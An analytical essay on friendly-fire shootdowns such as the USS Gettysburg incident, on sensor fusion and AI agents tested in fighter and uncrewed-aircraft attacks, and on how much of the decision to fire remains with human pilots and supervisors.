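Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F that was about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. A ship's control room differs greatly from a cockpit, but the case is useful here because the crew acted on the same kind of shared picture that pilots use, built from radar, IFF and Link 16. The Navy also released its 152-page investigation in December 2025, and no comparable public record exists for a fighter with a fused display.

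The two main ways of recognising a friendly aircraft, Link 16 and IFF, were unreliable at the same time. Air Force Times reports that Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' list of IFF faults. The system left old IFF data on the screen, didn't always display replies in the newest military mode, and sometimes failed to match replies with tracks from a network through which ships and aircraft share radar data. The investigators also found a problem with the Link 16 messages in which friendly aircraft report their own position.

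Radar coverage was also poor. The crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shooting. The E-2D, a radar aircraft overhead, was having radar trouble. These gaps probably made it harder to track the fighters continuously on their way back. A continuous track would have been good evidence of where they came from.

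People in the control room wrongly believed that Link 16 and IFF were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. The crew first had the two returning fighters tagged as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and then mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. Yemen's Houthi forces had just fired such missiles and drones at the ships, sooner than the crew expected, in response to US air strikes that day. An aircraft descending toward a carrier can also look similar to a missile flying at one.

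The ship fired two missiles within about a minute. The crew of the first F/A-18F, a jet that had been refuelling others, thought the missile was meant for a Houthi drone until it turned toward them. They ejected just before it hit. The second crew considered ejecting, but switched on their afterburners and watched the missile pass one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The ship also targeted a third fighter but didn't fire at it.

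The rest of the strike group had better information by then. In the minute the ship fired its first missile, the group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks on a display where the supposed cruise missile was. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." But the officer in charge of the group's watch took almost five minutes to order the ship to hold or cease fire. The ship had fired both missiles within the first minute, so only a nearly immediate order could have stopped the second, but the delay still left the third fighter at risk.

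The investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team couldn't help him regain it. They judged that his decision to shoot was wrong, given all the information available to him, and concluded that people at several levels could have prevented it. The War Zone quotes them as calling the decision "neither responsible nor prudent", but the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* quotes the phrase as "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Navy removed the captain from his post the following month. It redacted many of the conclusions, including those on accountability.

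The captain had inherited some of the problem. In the 45 days before the shooting, his ship operated with the strike group on only seven, although it was responsible for the group's air defence. It returned to the group three days before the shooting and took no part in planning the strikes. Senior officers later switched some jets from strikes to defence, which surprised the captain enough that he called his superiors with his concerns. The Navy's summary, published by Seawaves, lists too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people didn't challenge decisions firmly enough. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group.

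The IFF fault also affected other ships. A Navy officer told reporters that it was "across the board". A more careful captain on another ship could therefore have faced the same misleading screen, though this doesn't excuse the decision to shoot. Since the shooting, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that these ships use, and has started 15 training initiatives.

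### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

The United States and Israel began military operations against Iran on 28 February 2026. On the third day, at about 7 a.m. local time, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. In a statement that day, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM said Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down the jets during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

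"Air defences" can mean missile batteries or fighters, and CENTCOM didn't specify which. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who said at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. The Wall Street Journal attributed all three losses to one such aircraft, according to The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, which adds that the damage to one of the jets fits an air-to-air attack. CENTCOM declined to comment on this because an investigation was under way.

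These accounts don't establish what the Kuwaiti pilot's sensors reported, what identity the display showed, or what, if anything, a controller told the pilot. The IFF equipment could have failed on either side. A controller could have declared the jets hostile, someone could have attached a correct "hostile" label to the wrong track, or the pilot could have misidentified the jets by eye. All of these explanations fit what is publicly known, and resemblance to an earlier case is not a sound reason to choose one.

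The pilot had good reason to expect enemy aircraft. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* reports that a Qatari F-15 had that week shot down two Iranian Su-24 bombers on their way to attack an air base in Qatar. That makes the mistake easier to understand but doesn't explain why the safeguards against it failed.

### The F-16 near Hormuz, December 2026

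Another possible case is still under investigation. On 4 December 2026, a US Air Force F-16 pilot ejected near the coast of Oman, close to the Strait of Hormuz. An unmanned boat reached the pilot before a rescue team completed the recovery. The CENTCOM statement quoted in *US F-16 crashes near Iran* (Bickerton, 2026) gives no cause.

In the first explanation, a US official told CBS News that an Iranian surface-to-air missile was believed to have hit the jet, according to The National's *US F-16 jet goes down in Strait of Hormuz and pilot rescued* (2026). Iran's Mehr news agency announced that the country's air defences had shot the aircraft down, then deleted its posts and apologised, while Iran's armed forces claimed that another US F-16 had hit it by mistake.

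By the next day, US investigators were considering friendly fire, according to reports from several American news organisations, summarised by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *US military investigates possible friendly fire incident downing F-16 fighter*. Hindustan Times' *US probing downed F-16 near Strait of Hormuz as potential friendly fire* repeats the reasons officials gave CNN. US intelligence had seen no flashes on the ground to suggest a launch, and in intercepted messages Iranian officials asked each other who had shot the jet down. The jet had also fallen in Omani waters without entering Iranian airspace, where Iran concentrates its defences. This evidence counts against an Iranian missile, but it comes from unnamed officials in the first days of an inquiry and does not rule out a mechanical fault.

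*NYT*, an article in the Russian newspaper АиФ, gives a second-hand account of a more specific conjecture, which the New York Times attributed to an anonymous source. In this version, a second F-16 was aiming at an Iranian missile and locked on to the other fighter by mistake. If so, the pilot may have identified the intended target correctly, and the error would have been in matching the radar's measurements to the wrong object.

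The Chinese report *自家F-16打了自家F-16？* (观察者网, 2026) cites a US official who said that near misses with friendly forces were not rare around the strait. That remark may matter more in the long run than the cause of this crash. US aircraft there escort ships and shoot down drones and missiles, and sometimes fly close to their targets. This makes it hard to tell friend from target, even for a pilot who knows that both are present.

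### Sorting the faults

The inquiries into the three older cases give enough detail to separate the faults. The table omits the F-16 that attacked a Patriot battery, and some entries could fit in more than one row.

| | Black Hawks, 1994 | Aircraft shot down by Patriot, 2003 | USS Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Electronic identification failed, and the pilots flew past too fast and too far away to see markings | Mode IV IFF performed poorly | IFF was faulty and radar coverage was reduced |
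| Fusion | The AWACS crew's knowledge never reached the pilots | Software classified aircraft as missiles, and units couldn't match their tracks | The system failed to match IFF replies with shared tracks, and Link 16 was unreliable |
| Display | None in GAO's summary | Displays suited missile attacks better than crowded skies | Old IFF data stayed on the screen |
| Training | Pilots ignored the reporting rule, and the wingman kept quiet | Crews had practised mainly against ballistic missiles and learned to trust the software | The ship had rarely worked with its group, and its crew didn't challenge the captain |
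| Command | Planners hadn't integrated Army and Air Force flights | Procedures let a largely automatic system fire in skies full of friendly aircraft | The captain fired, and the strike group was slow to order a halt |

Electronic identification failed in all three attacks, which is a strong argument for better IFF. But those failures can't fully explain the attacks, because friendly aircraft fail to reply far more often than anyone shoots at them. The attacks happened when nothing else in the shooter's tactical picture made up for the missing reply.

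In two of the cases, others on the same side knew about the friendly aircraft, but the shooters didn't receive that information or didn't take it in. The AWACS crew knew about the helicopters, and the Truman's crew was waiting for its own jets to land. A better sensor on the F-15 or the cruiser could have closed that gap. A reliable way to share what others already knew could also have closed it, probably more cheaply.

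Gettysburg's crew also lacked information about its own equipment. When a screen shows no friendly reply, the aircraft may not have sent one, or the ship may have failed to receive or display it. The screen looks the same in both cases, and as the earlier calculations showed, a missing reply is weak evidence of an enemy when friendly replies often go missing. A crew can test its equipment by querying an aircraft it already knows to be friendly, such as the ship's own helicopter. If that aircraft doesn't appear as friendly either, the crew should stop treating missing replies as a warning sign. Software could run this check continuously and mark every affected track, so that crews wouldn't have to rely on the previous watch to report the problem.

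A crew that mistakes friendly aircraft for hostile ones can easily attack more than one. The F-15 pilots shot down two helicopters, Gettysburg fired at two fighters and targeted a third, and the Kuwaiti forces shot down three. If the chance of wrongly attacking a friendly aircraft were one in 1,000 each time, and the errors were independent, three in a row would happen once in a billion. The real chance is far higher because the same faulty IFF, bad report or mistaken belief affects every aircraft in the group. Safety estimates that multiply small risks would therefore badly understate the danger to a formation. This also means the most useful time to stop and check may be just after the first shot, when a friendly crew can sometimes still call for help.

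### What fusion might have changed

None of these cases is known to involve a failure of the fusion software in a fifth-generation fighter such as the F-22 or F-35. The shooters were F-15s, Patriot batteries, a cruiser and, according to press reports, a Kuwaiti F/A-18. If another F-16 shot down the one near Hormuz, that shooter was also an older type. Patriot and Aegis combine and classify data automatically, so the 2003 and 2024 cases show what can go wrong in such software, but they can't be used to estimate the F-35's error rate.

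The lack of a publicly known friendly-fire case involving the F-35 doesn't show that its identifications are safe, because a fighter that seldom fires in crowded airspace would have no such cases with almost any display. A comparison would need the number of times F-35 pilots fired at aircraft, or nearly did, and how many friendly aircraft were close by.

A fused picture could plausibly have saved the Black Hawks. If the AWACS crew had put a friendly label on the helicopters' tracks and sent it by datalink, the F-15 pilots would have seen it without asking. But the crew would still have had to apply the label and keep it on the right track, and the same crew didn't mention the Black Hawks when the pilots twice reported contacts they couldn't identify.

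Even an excellent display might have done little for the Tornado's crew, because it was the battery that needed the tactical picture. The safety of friendly aircraft depends on what the least informed shooter nearby can see. That is a reason to fund links between old and new equipment, even when a new sensor for the newest fighter looks more attractive.

Gettysburg already had a sophisticated shared picture, and its crew went wrong by trusting it while parts of it were broken. A better fusion engine might have detected that the group's other displays showed friendly tracks in the same place and warned of the conflict. But with the links and IFF failing, it might have received no conflicting data and shown the same wrong identity in a cleaner display.

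### Attacks that didn't happen

A fair assessment of fusion must also count the mistaken attacks it prevents, which seldom enter the public record. A pilot who sees a friendly symbol and ignores the track may not realise that they would have fired if they had been using an older display.

The third fighter that Gettysburg targeted is a rare exception. The crew didn't fire, and the public knows about it only because the same crew had just hit one jet and nearly hit another. If the crew had targeted only that fighter and not fired, the event might have appeared only in an internal report or gone unrecorded. The official's remark about near misses around Hormuz suggests that many such events occur, but the official gave no number and didn't explain what prevented the shots.

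Comparisons between systems are unreliable because the public record includes the mistaken attacks that happened but not those a display prevented. Suppose crews with an older display would make ten mistaken attacks in a campaign, and a fused display prevents nine of them. The public record shows one. In a quieter campaign, crews with older displays might have only one opportunity for such a mistake and make it, so the record again shows one. The two displays would look equally safe, although the first campaign would have had ten mistaken attacks without fusion.

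A count of aircraft lost could hide the harm from a fused display as well as the benefit, because the display might cause mistakes that crews catch at the last moment by radio or by eye. To measure either effect, air forces would have to search their mission recordings for every friendly aircraft that a crew targeted or labelled hostile, whether or not anyone fired, and note which piece of information changed the decision.

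## Software that recommends or carries out an attack

The F-35's fusion engine labels a track, and the pilot decides what to do about it. Several air forces are now testing software that either recommends when the pilot should fire or flies an armed aircraft with nobody on board. Parasuraman and colleagues describe four stages that can be automated: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The software being tested extends automation from the first two stages to the last two. Project Overwatch only identified emitters, so it stayed within the analysis stage.

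Some weapons, including the Patriot batteries of 2003 and the AMRAAM missile, have automated the later stages of an attack for years. The aircraft systems described here are newer, and the public evidence about them comes from tests and demonstrations, not combat.

### What a recommendation adds to a label

A recommendation depends on how much each possible result matters, as well as on an accurate label. Suppose a pilot has one missile left and sees two red diamonds. Target A is 97% likely to be hostile, and the missile has a 70% chance of hitting it. Target B is 99.5% likely to be hostile, but the missile has only a 50% chance of hitting it.

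If the software counts only enemy aircraft destroyed, it will recommend attacking A, which has an expected score of 0.68 against 0.50 for B. If it also subtracts 19 points for each friendly aircraft shot down, it will recommend B, because A's expected score falls to 0.28 and B's to 0.45. The sensor data and the labels are the same in both cases. Someone had to choose the 19-point penalty, and a pilot who sees only "attack A" can't tell what penalty the software used.

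### Centaur in the Gripen E

The best-documented attempt to automate this stage in a crewed fighter is Centaur, an AI agent (a program that chooses actions as well as analysing data) from the German company Helsing. The Swedish manufacturer Saab flew Centaur in one of its Gripen E fighters in May and June 2025.

According to Helsing (2025), Centaur had full control of the aircraft's manoeuvres once the pilot switched it on. It used data from the Gripen's sensors to plan its flight, approach an opponent beyond visual range and evade threats. A safety pilot could take back control at any time. Centaur did not launch weapons but left that to the pilot. Helsing writes that it gave the pilot "fire commands", which sounds stronger than Saab's (2025) wording that it "cued the pilot to fire". The weapons were simulated, according to TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*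 (2025).

On the third flight, on 3 June, the opponent was a real Gripen D with a human pilot. The team varied the starting distance, speeds and angles of approach. A radar aircraft gave both fighters extra targeting data. In some runs, the team cut off command-and-control data to test whether Centaur still worked.

Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first* gives a different account, in which the first two flights took place in a simulator and the pilot carried out Centaur's commands on the third. Saab and Helsing, which took part in the flights, both write that the aircraft handed control to Centaur. Shephard may have meant that only the opponents were simulated on the first two flights, which would fit Saab's statement that the third flight used a real one.

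Neither company reported in its announcement how many engagements Centaur won, how often the pilot followed its cues, or whether any cue was wrong. The flights are good evidence that Centaur can control a real fighter using real sensor data, but much weaker evidence about the quality of its advice. The accounts also mention only one opponent, so Centaur apparently didn't have to deal with an unidentified aircraft that might be friendly.

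Helsing trains Centaur with self-play reinforcement learning, in which the agent fights a huge number of simulated battles against versions of itself, and the training software adjusts it to favour actions that led to high scores. Helsing claims that Centaur can gain decades of virtual experience in 24 hours. If hitting an enemy earns one point and hitting a friend costs 19, the agent should learn to recommend firing only when the probability that the target is an enemy is above 95%, the same threshold as in the earlier labelling example. But if the simulated battles contain no friendly aircraft, the penalty never applies, and the agent can't learn this caution from training, however large the penalty is. Neither announcement specifies how Helsing scores the battles or whether they include friendly and civilian aircraft.

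Control of the aircraft's movements also affects the decision to shoot, even if the pilot still fires the weapon. By the time a cue appears, the software has already chosen the aircraft's distance, angle and exposure to return fire. A pilot who would have stayed farther away to get a better identification may no longer have that option. Johan Segertoft, who runs Saab's Gripen business, argues that Centaur frees the pilot, who remains in command, to think about other things. If pilots used that time to check the target's identity, Centaur could make attacks safer. The companies haven't reported whether the test pilots did so.

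In September 2026, dpa-AFX's *Helsing-Drohnenjet schlägt im Simulator echte Piloten* reported that Centaur had beaten two former military pilots several times in a simulator, at a Helsing demonstration for Germany's digital minister. A company demonstration against two pilots is weak evidence of how Centaur would do against a trained squadron. Helsing also plans to use Centaur in an uncrewed jet, the CA-1 Europa (Taylor, 2026, *Autonomous combat aircraft to be developed by HENSOLDT and Helsing*), and hopes to fly the aircraft for the first time in 2027.

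### US tests of AI for long-range combat

The US Air Force does similar work with the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 used for research. AI agents flew it in 12 tests in December 2022. According to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, some of the agents fought a simulated opponent one-on-one beyond visual range, while others practised dogfighting. The Air Force flew the X-62A against a crewed F-16 in September 2023, but in a close-range dogfight, where identification is much less of a problem.

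The most recent published test, HAVE HEAT, took place in April 2026. An Air Force account by Chase Kohler describes an AI agent that used data from an infrared search-and-track pod to steer the X-62A to an airborne target. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* reports that the target was a T-38 training jet and that the sensor data was live, not simulated. DefenseScoop (2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights.

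This is a useful advance because real infrared data contain gaps and false detections that a simulation may leave out. But HAVE HEAT tested the link between sensing and manoeuvring, not the choice to shoot. Intercepting an aircraft means flying into position on it, and air forces intercept many aircraft that they never attack. The number of trials is also small. Even 27 independent intercepts without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

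The X-62A is an experimental aircraft that belongs to a test pilot school, so Lockheed Martin, which supplied the pod and the agent, overstates the result when it claims that the agent worked reliably aboard an "operational combat aircraft". In a separate set of flights that month, HAVE HOLIDAYS, the school tested safety rules and computing hardware meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operators. Such limits could matter as much as the agent's skill, because they would still apply if the agent learned something its designers didn't intend.

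### Missile tests from uncrewed aircraft

Three countries have recently fired air-to-air missiles from uncrewed jets. Most of these aircraft are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, and the US Air Force calls its version Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA).

The clearest public account is of an Australian test that Boeing announced on 9 December 2025. According to Boeing (2025), three aircraft took off from separate places: an uncrewed MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an F/A-18F fighter and an E-7A, a large crewed radar aircraft. Once they were airborne, an operator aboard the E-7A took charge of the MQ-28. The F/A-18F flew in formation with the MQ-28, identified and tracked the target, and shared the track with the other two aircraft. The MQ-28 adjusted its position, received authorisation from the E-7A, and fired an AMRAAM. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) confirms that the missile destroyed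 the target, a jet-powered Phoenix drone.

By Boeing's account, another aircraft found and identified the target and a person approved the shot, so the MQ-28 got into position and launched the missile unaided but did not do the rest. Boeing still calls the test a demonstration of "autonomous end-to-end combat capabilities". The target was a drone that the testers had put there. The test shows that the three aircraft could pass a track and an order between them accurately enough for a hit, but not how they would tell friends from enemies. The MQ-28 has not entered service. Australia has agreed to buy seven more for close to $1 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test*.

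Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, briefly mentions that Turkey's Kizilelma drone launched two Turkish-made Gökdoğan missiles in December 2025, one of them at a real target drone, shortly before the Australian test. He doesn't say whose radar supplied the track or who authorised the launches. A hit would demonstrate much more autonomy if the Kizilelma had found the target itself than if a crewed fighter had pointed it out.

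The first American test followed in July 2026, when an Anduril YFQ-44A Fury fired an AMRAAM over the Mojave Desert. Anduril's Mark Shushnar told Trevithick's publication that the company's software took in a target track, an operator instructed the aircraft to engage it, and the aircraft fired. He didn't say where the track came from. The target was "digital", meaning it existed only as data, and the missile was inert, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026).

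General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, nevertheless told Breaking Defense (2026) that the missile "was tracking the target". Both statements can be true, because "inert" normally means that a missile has no live warhead, and the aircraft could have sent it position updates for an imaginary target. But the missile's own radar can't detect an imaginary aircraft, so the test can't show that the last part of the attack would work.

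The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that these aircraft will not use weapons autonomously and that only a human operator can decide to release one. In the same announcement, General Dale White says the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are consistent if the operator picks the target and the aircraft carries out the later steps, such as preparing the missile and launching it at a suitable moment. The announcement doesn't explain what the parameters can include or how long an approval lasts.

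In the latest test, in November 2026, a General Atomics YFQ-42A Vengeance fired an AMRAAM from its internal weapons bay over the China Lake range in California, again at a digital target, according to D'Urso's *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (2026). The internal bay helps keep the aircraft hard to detect on radar. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026) calls the test a "complex weapons shot" but doesn't say where the track came from or who approved the launch.

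Both American types are in production, and the Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032. The production orders suggest that the Air Force is confident in the aircraft, but they don't mean the aircraft are in service. Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* reports that both types were due to join crewed aircraft in the Emerald Flag exercise in December 2026.

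Three of the tests have enough public detail to place on the four stages:

| | Centaur in the Gripen E | MQ-28 | YFQ-44A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The Gripen's sensors and a radar aircraft | The F/A-18F | Source not disclosed |
| Analysing it | Not described | The F/A-18F identified the target | The aircraft received a finished track |
| Choosing | Software chose the manoeuvres and recommended when to fire | An E-7A operator approved the attack | An operator ordered the attack |
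| Acting | Software flew the aircraft, and the pilot had the simulated weapons | The MQ-28 moved into position and fired | The aircraft fired |

Centaur automated more of the attack decision than the uncrewed aircraft, which carried out the attack automatically after people elsewhere had chosen the target.

### One person, several aircraft

If people keep approving each attack, someone has to supervise the uncrewed aircraft, and air forces want one person to supervise several. An earlier US plan paired 1,000 uncrewed aircraft with 500 crewed fighters, or two for each, according to New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history*. Testing has only begun to reach that level. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to direct an MQ-20, an older drone standing in for the new types. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reports that a General Atomics executive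 admitted it is hard to manage a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons. By February 2026, the companies had replaced that arrangement with control software that ran on the F-22.

In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A for the first time. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the pilot gave broad orders, which the aircraft's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* adds that the pilot had only one aircraft to direct and that the Air Force hasn't disclosed what the tasks were. An Australian E-7A has controlled two real MQ-28s and a third, virtual one, according to an official quoted in TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*.

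Each additional aircraft leaves the supervisor less time per target. Suppose that four aircraft each request a decision every 30 seconds. The supervisor would then have an average of 7.5 seconds for each request, though many requests would concern routes or fuel instead of weapons. For any interval, the average time per request is the interval divided by the number of aircraft.

| Aircraft supervised | Time per request with full attention | Time per request with half attention |
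|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 2 | 15 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| 4 | 7.5 seconds | 3.75 seconds |

An operator in the back of an E-7A might be able to give the task full attention. An F-22 pilot also has to fly the aircraft and watch for threats, so the last column is probably closer to that pilot's situation, though it may still be too optimistic.

The average also hides the effect of waiting. Requests don't arrive at regular intervals, and while the supervisor considers one, others queue. If requests come at random moments and each takes the same time s to answer, a standard formula gives the average wait W before the supervisor starts on a new one:

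W = ρs / 2(1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the supervisor's time spent on requests. If a request arrives every 7.5 seconds on average and each takes five seconds to answer, ρ is two-thirds and the average wait is five seconds. If each answer takes seven seconds instead, ρ rises to 93% and the average wait to 49 seconds. Two more seconds of checking per request add 44 seconds to the average wait, and in that time two fighters approaching each other at a combined 500 metres per second close by 22 kilometres. If each answer takes 7.5 seconds or more, the queue keeps growing. A careful supervisor would soon learn that checking causes long delays, and would have a strong reason to approve requests at a glance.

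Real requests would probably bunch together even more, because four aircraft flying together will often detect the same enemy formation at once. If all four send a request at the same moment and each answer takes 7.5 seconds, the last aircraft waits 30 seconds.

Designers could reduce the load by having each aircraft send a request only every two minutes. With four aircraft, the supervisor would again have 30 seconds for each request. But each answer would have to cover two minutes of flight, or 30 kilometres at 250 metres per second, and the situation could change completely in that time. The supervisor would therefore be approving a plan in advance and leaving the software to decide the details.

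The supervisor also depends on sensors they don't control. In the Australian test, the E-7A operator approved an attack on a target that the F/A-18F had identified. The E-7A's own radar could have confirmed the target's position but not its identity. A fighter pilot whose uncrewed aircraft are far ahead may not be able to confirm even the position. In their own aircraft, pilots who doubt a label can turn for a better view or point a sensor at the target. To get a second look from an uncrewed aircraft, they have to send an instruction, wait for the aircraft to carry it out and study the result, which could easily take longer than 7.5 seconds.

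All of this relies on a radio link. FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight* reports that the F-22 operates under very strict limits on radio transmissions, because an enemy could use them to find the aircraft. A pilot who wants to stay hidden therefore has a reason not to ask for more information.

When several armed aircraft share tracks, familiar fusion faults can also produce extra requests for permission to attack. If two uncrewed aircraft track the same enemy and their software fails to match the tracks, the supervisor will see two targets and receive two requests. Approving both would waste a missile, while approving only one could leave the supervisor believing that a second enemy is still out there.

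A more dangerous fault could occur after the supervisor has correctly approved an attack. The approval applies to a track, and the aircraft may need time to get into position before firing. If the target crosses paths with a friendly fighter before then and the software swaps their identities, the approval will pass to the friendly fighter along with the "hostile" label. A pilot firing the missile has a last chance to notice the change, but a supervisor may already be dealing with the next request. The software could guard against this by cancelling an approval whenever it is unclear which measurements belong to the track, though every cancellation would add another request to the queue.

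## How much of the choice remains with the pilot

The supervisor of several uncrewed aircraft may have only seconds to approve an attack, using evidence that another aircraft collected. A pilot in a fused cockpit is much closer to the weapon, but also acts on a track that software has built and labelled. Lawyers, social scientists and military officers disagree about how much of the decision this leaves to the pilot, partly because the decision has at least seven parts and they often treat it as a single act.

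### One shot, part by part

In the earlier example, two sides start 80 kilometres apart and close at 500 metres per second, so an F-35 pilot who wants to fire at 40 kilometres has 80 seconds before launch. The display shows one contact as a red diamond, and the pilot launches an AMRAAM at it. The table shows who or what decides each part of the attack. Lockheed hasn't published details of many of the aircraft's controls, so some entries are inferences.

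| Part of the attack | Who or what settles it | What the pilot can inspect | What the pilot can change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the sensors look | The fusion engine, with search settings from the mission data file | Little that is publicly documented | Can ask for a closer look at a target |
| Which measurements form the track | The fusion engine | One sensor's tracks at a time | Probably nothing directly (inferred) |
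| Identity | The fusion engine, using the mission data file, IFF and datalinks | The symbol, and perhaps some of the evidence (inferred) | Can ask a controller or look for new evidence |
| Whether the engagement rule is met | The ROE assistant, using a rule that people chose | Probably the result (inferred) | Can hold fire even if the track meets the rule |
| Priority | The fusion engine for sensor time, the pilot or flight leader for the attack | The tactical picture | Can choose another target |
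| Firing solution | The fire control software, using the fused track | Whether the target is within range (inferred) | Can wait or fly to a better position |
| Trigger | The pilot | Whatever the display shows | Can refuse to fire |

The pilot has the most control over which target to attack, when to fire and whether to fire at all, and the least over how the track was created and why it is red. If a track is wrongly marked red, refusing to fire would prevent the harm, whatever caused the error. Refusing doesn't help if the software has given an enemy a green circle or merged two enemies into one track, because the pilot may never know there was another decision to make.

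A pilot also needs a reason to refuse, and time to find one. Suppose that flying, sorting targets and talking to the rest of the flight take 50 of the 80 seconds. Suppose also that asking a controller about a contact and getting an answer takes ten seconds, and that looking at the tracks from three sensors takes five seconds per sensor. Checking one contact would then take 25 of the remaining 30 seconds, and checking four would take 100. The pilot therefore has to choose which contact to doubt, but the display gives no basis for choosing because it shows all four as identical red diamonds.

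Turning away buys more time, but it may also give the opponent the first shot.

Software carries out most of the steps before the pilot fires, but people decided in advance much of what it does. Engineers wrote the rules for pairing measurements, perhaps years earlier. Specialists prepared the mission data file, and commanders and their staffs set the rules of engagement. These people all made decisions about kinds of aircraft and kinds of evidence, while the pilot is often the only person who decides about the particular aircraft. By then, the software has reduced most of the evidence to a symbol.

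### The case that the pilot decides

Pilots relied on other people's work long before sensor fusion. *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), an article on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, uses the example of a crewed F-16 that has to attack a military compound with GPS-guided bombs. In such a planned attack, intelligence staff, lawyers and commanders normally choose and check the target before take-off. The pilot knows the target's coordinates, what the planners believe is there, and any restrictions on the attack, but usually can't verify the intelligence behind them. If cloud hides the compound, the pilot may release the bombs without seeing it, and the bombs steer themselves to the coordinates.

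Few people would conclude that nobody decided to attack the compound. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, argues that any analysis of human control should start from the military practice in which people exercise it. On this view, if a pilot doesn't know some details, that doesn't prove people have lost control, because planners, lawyers, commanders and pilots may share that control.

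Roorda (2015) goes further in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concluding that armed forces could in many situations lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input, provided the state follows steps like those in NATO's targeting doctrine and people still make the critical decisions about when and how to use the weapon. If he is right, an aircraft whose pilot approves every shot should be much easier to justify legally.

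The pilot also has to judge risks that sensors can't measure. Shooting may start a wider fight, use up the last missile before a more important target arrives, or draw the flight away from the bombers it is protecting. Two pilots with the same sensor picture could reasonably make different choices, which suggests that the software hasn't already made the decision.

A symbol on a fused display is not obviously a worse basis for an attack than a spoken report. In the 1991 Gulf War, pilots could attack an aircraft once an AWACS crew told them it was hostile, but they still fired the missile themselves and could have refused.

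These arguments are strongest for the decision to fight. They are weaker for identification, because nobody examined the aircraft behind the red diamond before it appeared. The planners of the F-16's attack had examined the compound itself, perhaps for days, but here people's earlier work consisted of general rules and library entries. A pilot could also ask an AWACS controller how they had identified an aircraft and get an answer, which isn't possible with a symbol on a display.

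### The case that others have already made the choice

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts made a strong case against relying on the person who fires the weapon in their 2021 report *Meaning-less Human Control*, which examined air defence systems, including Patriot. They argued that decades of automation had left operators with a small but extremely difficult role. In their view, meaningful control of an attack requires operators to understand how the system selects targets, where it tends to fail, and what is happening around them. Operators must also be able to question the system's output instead of just trusting it.

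An F-35 pilot meets these conditions only in part. The display gives a good view of where everyone is, and training can teach a pilot about the system's known weaknesses. Questioning a particular label is much harder, since the pilot may not see the evidence and may have only 30 seconds. Still, a fighter pilot has options that a missile crew on the ground lacks, such as flying to a better position or leaving the fight.

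Bode and Watts were also concerned that if armed forces accept operators who approve targets without understanding them, that practice can become the standard for later systems. This could make the step from a fused label to Centaur's recommendation to fire look small, although the recommendation covers a part of the decision that the label left to the pilot.

In *Algorithmic warfare and the reinvention of accuracy* (2020), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argues that talk of precision can hide doubts about how armed forces decide who is a legitimate target. A weapon can be precise, hitting what someone aimed at, even when the target is wrong. The fused track in the earlier example was accurate to 50 metres by 70 metres, but a pilot could not tell from that accuracy whose aircraft it was.

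Suchman's argument applies less fully to air combat than to the strikes on people that concern her most. Whether a man on the ground is a fighter can depend on contested judgements about his behaviour, whereas investigators can usually establish an aircraft's type and nationality afterwards. But whether the aircraft is about to attack, or is a transport on a harmless flight, can still be a matter of judgement, and a symbol on the display makes that judgement look as certain as a measurement.

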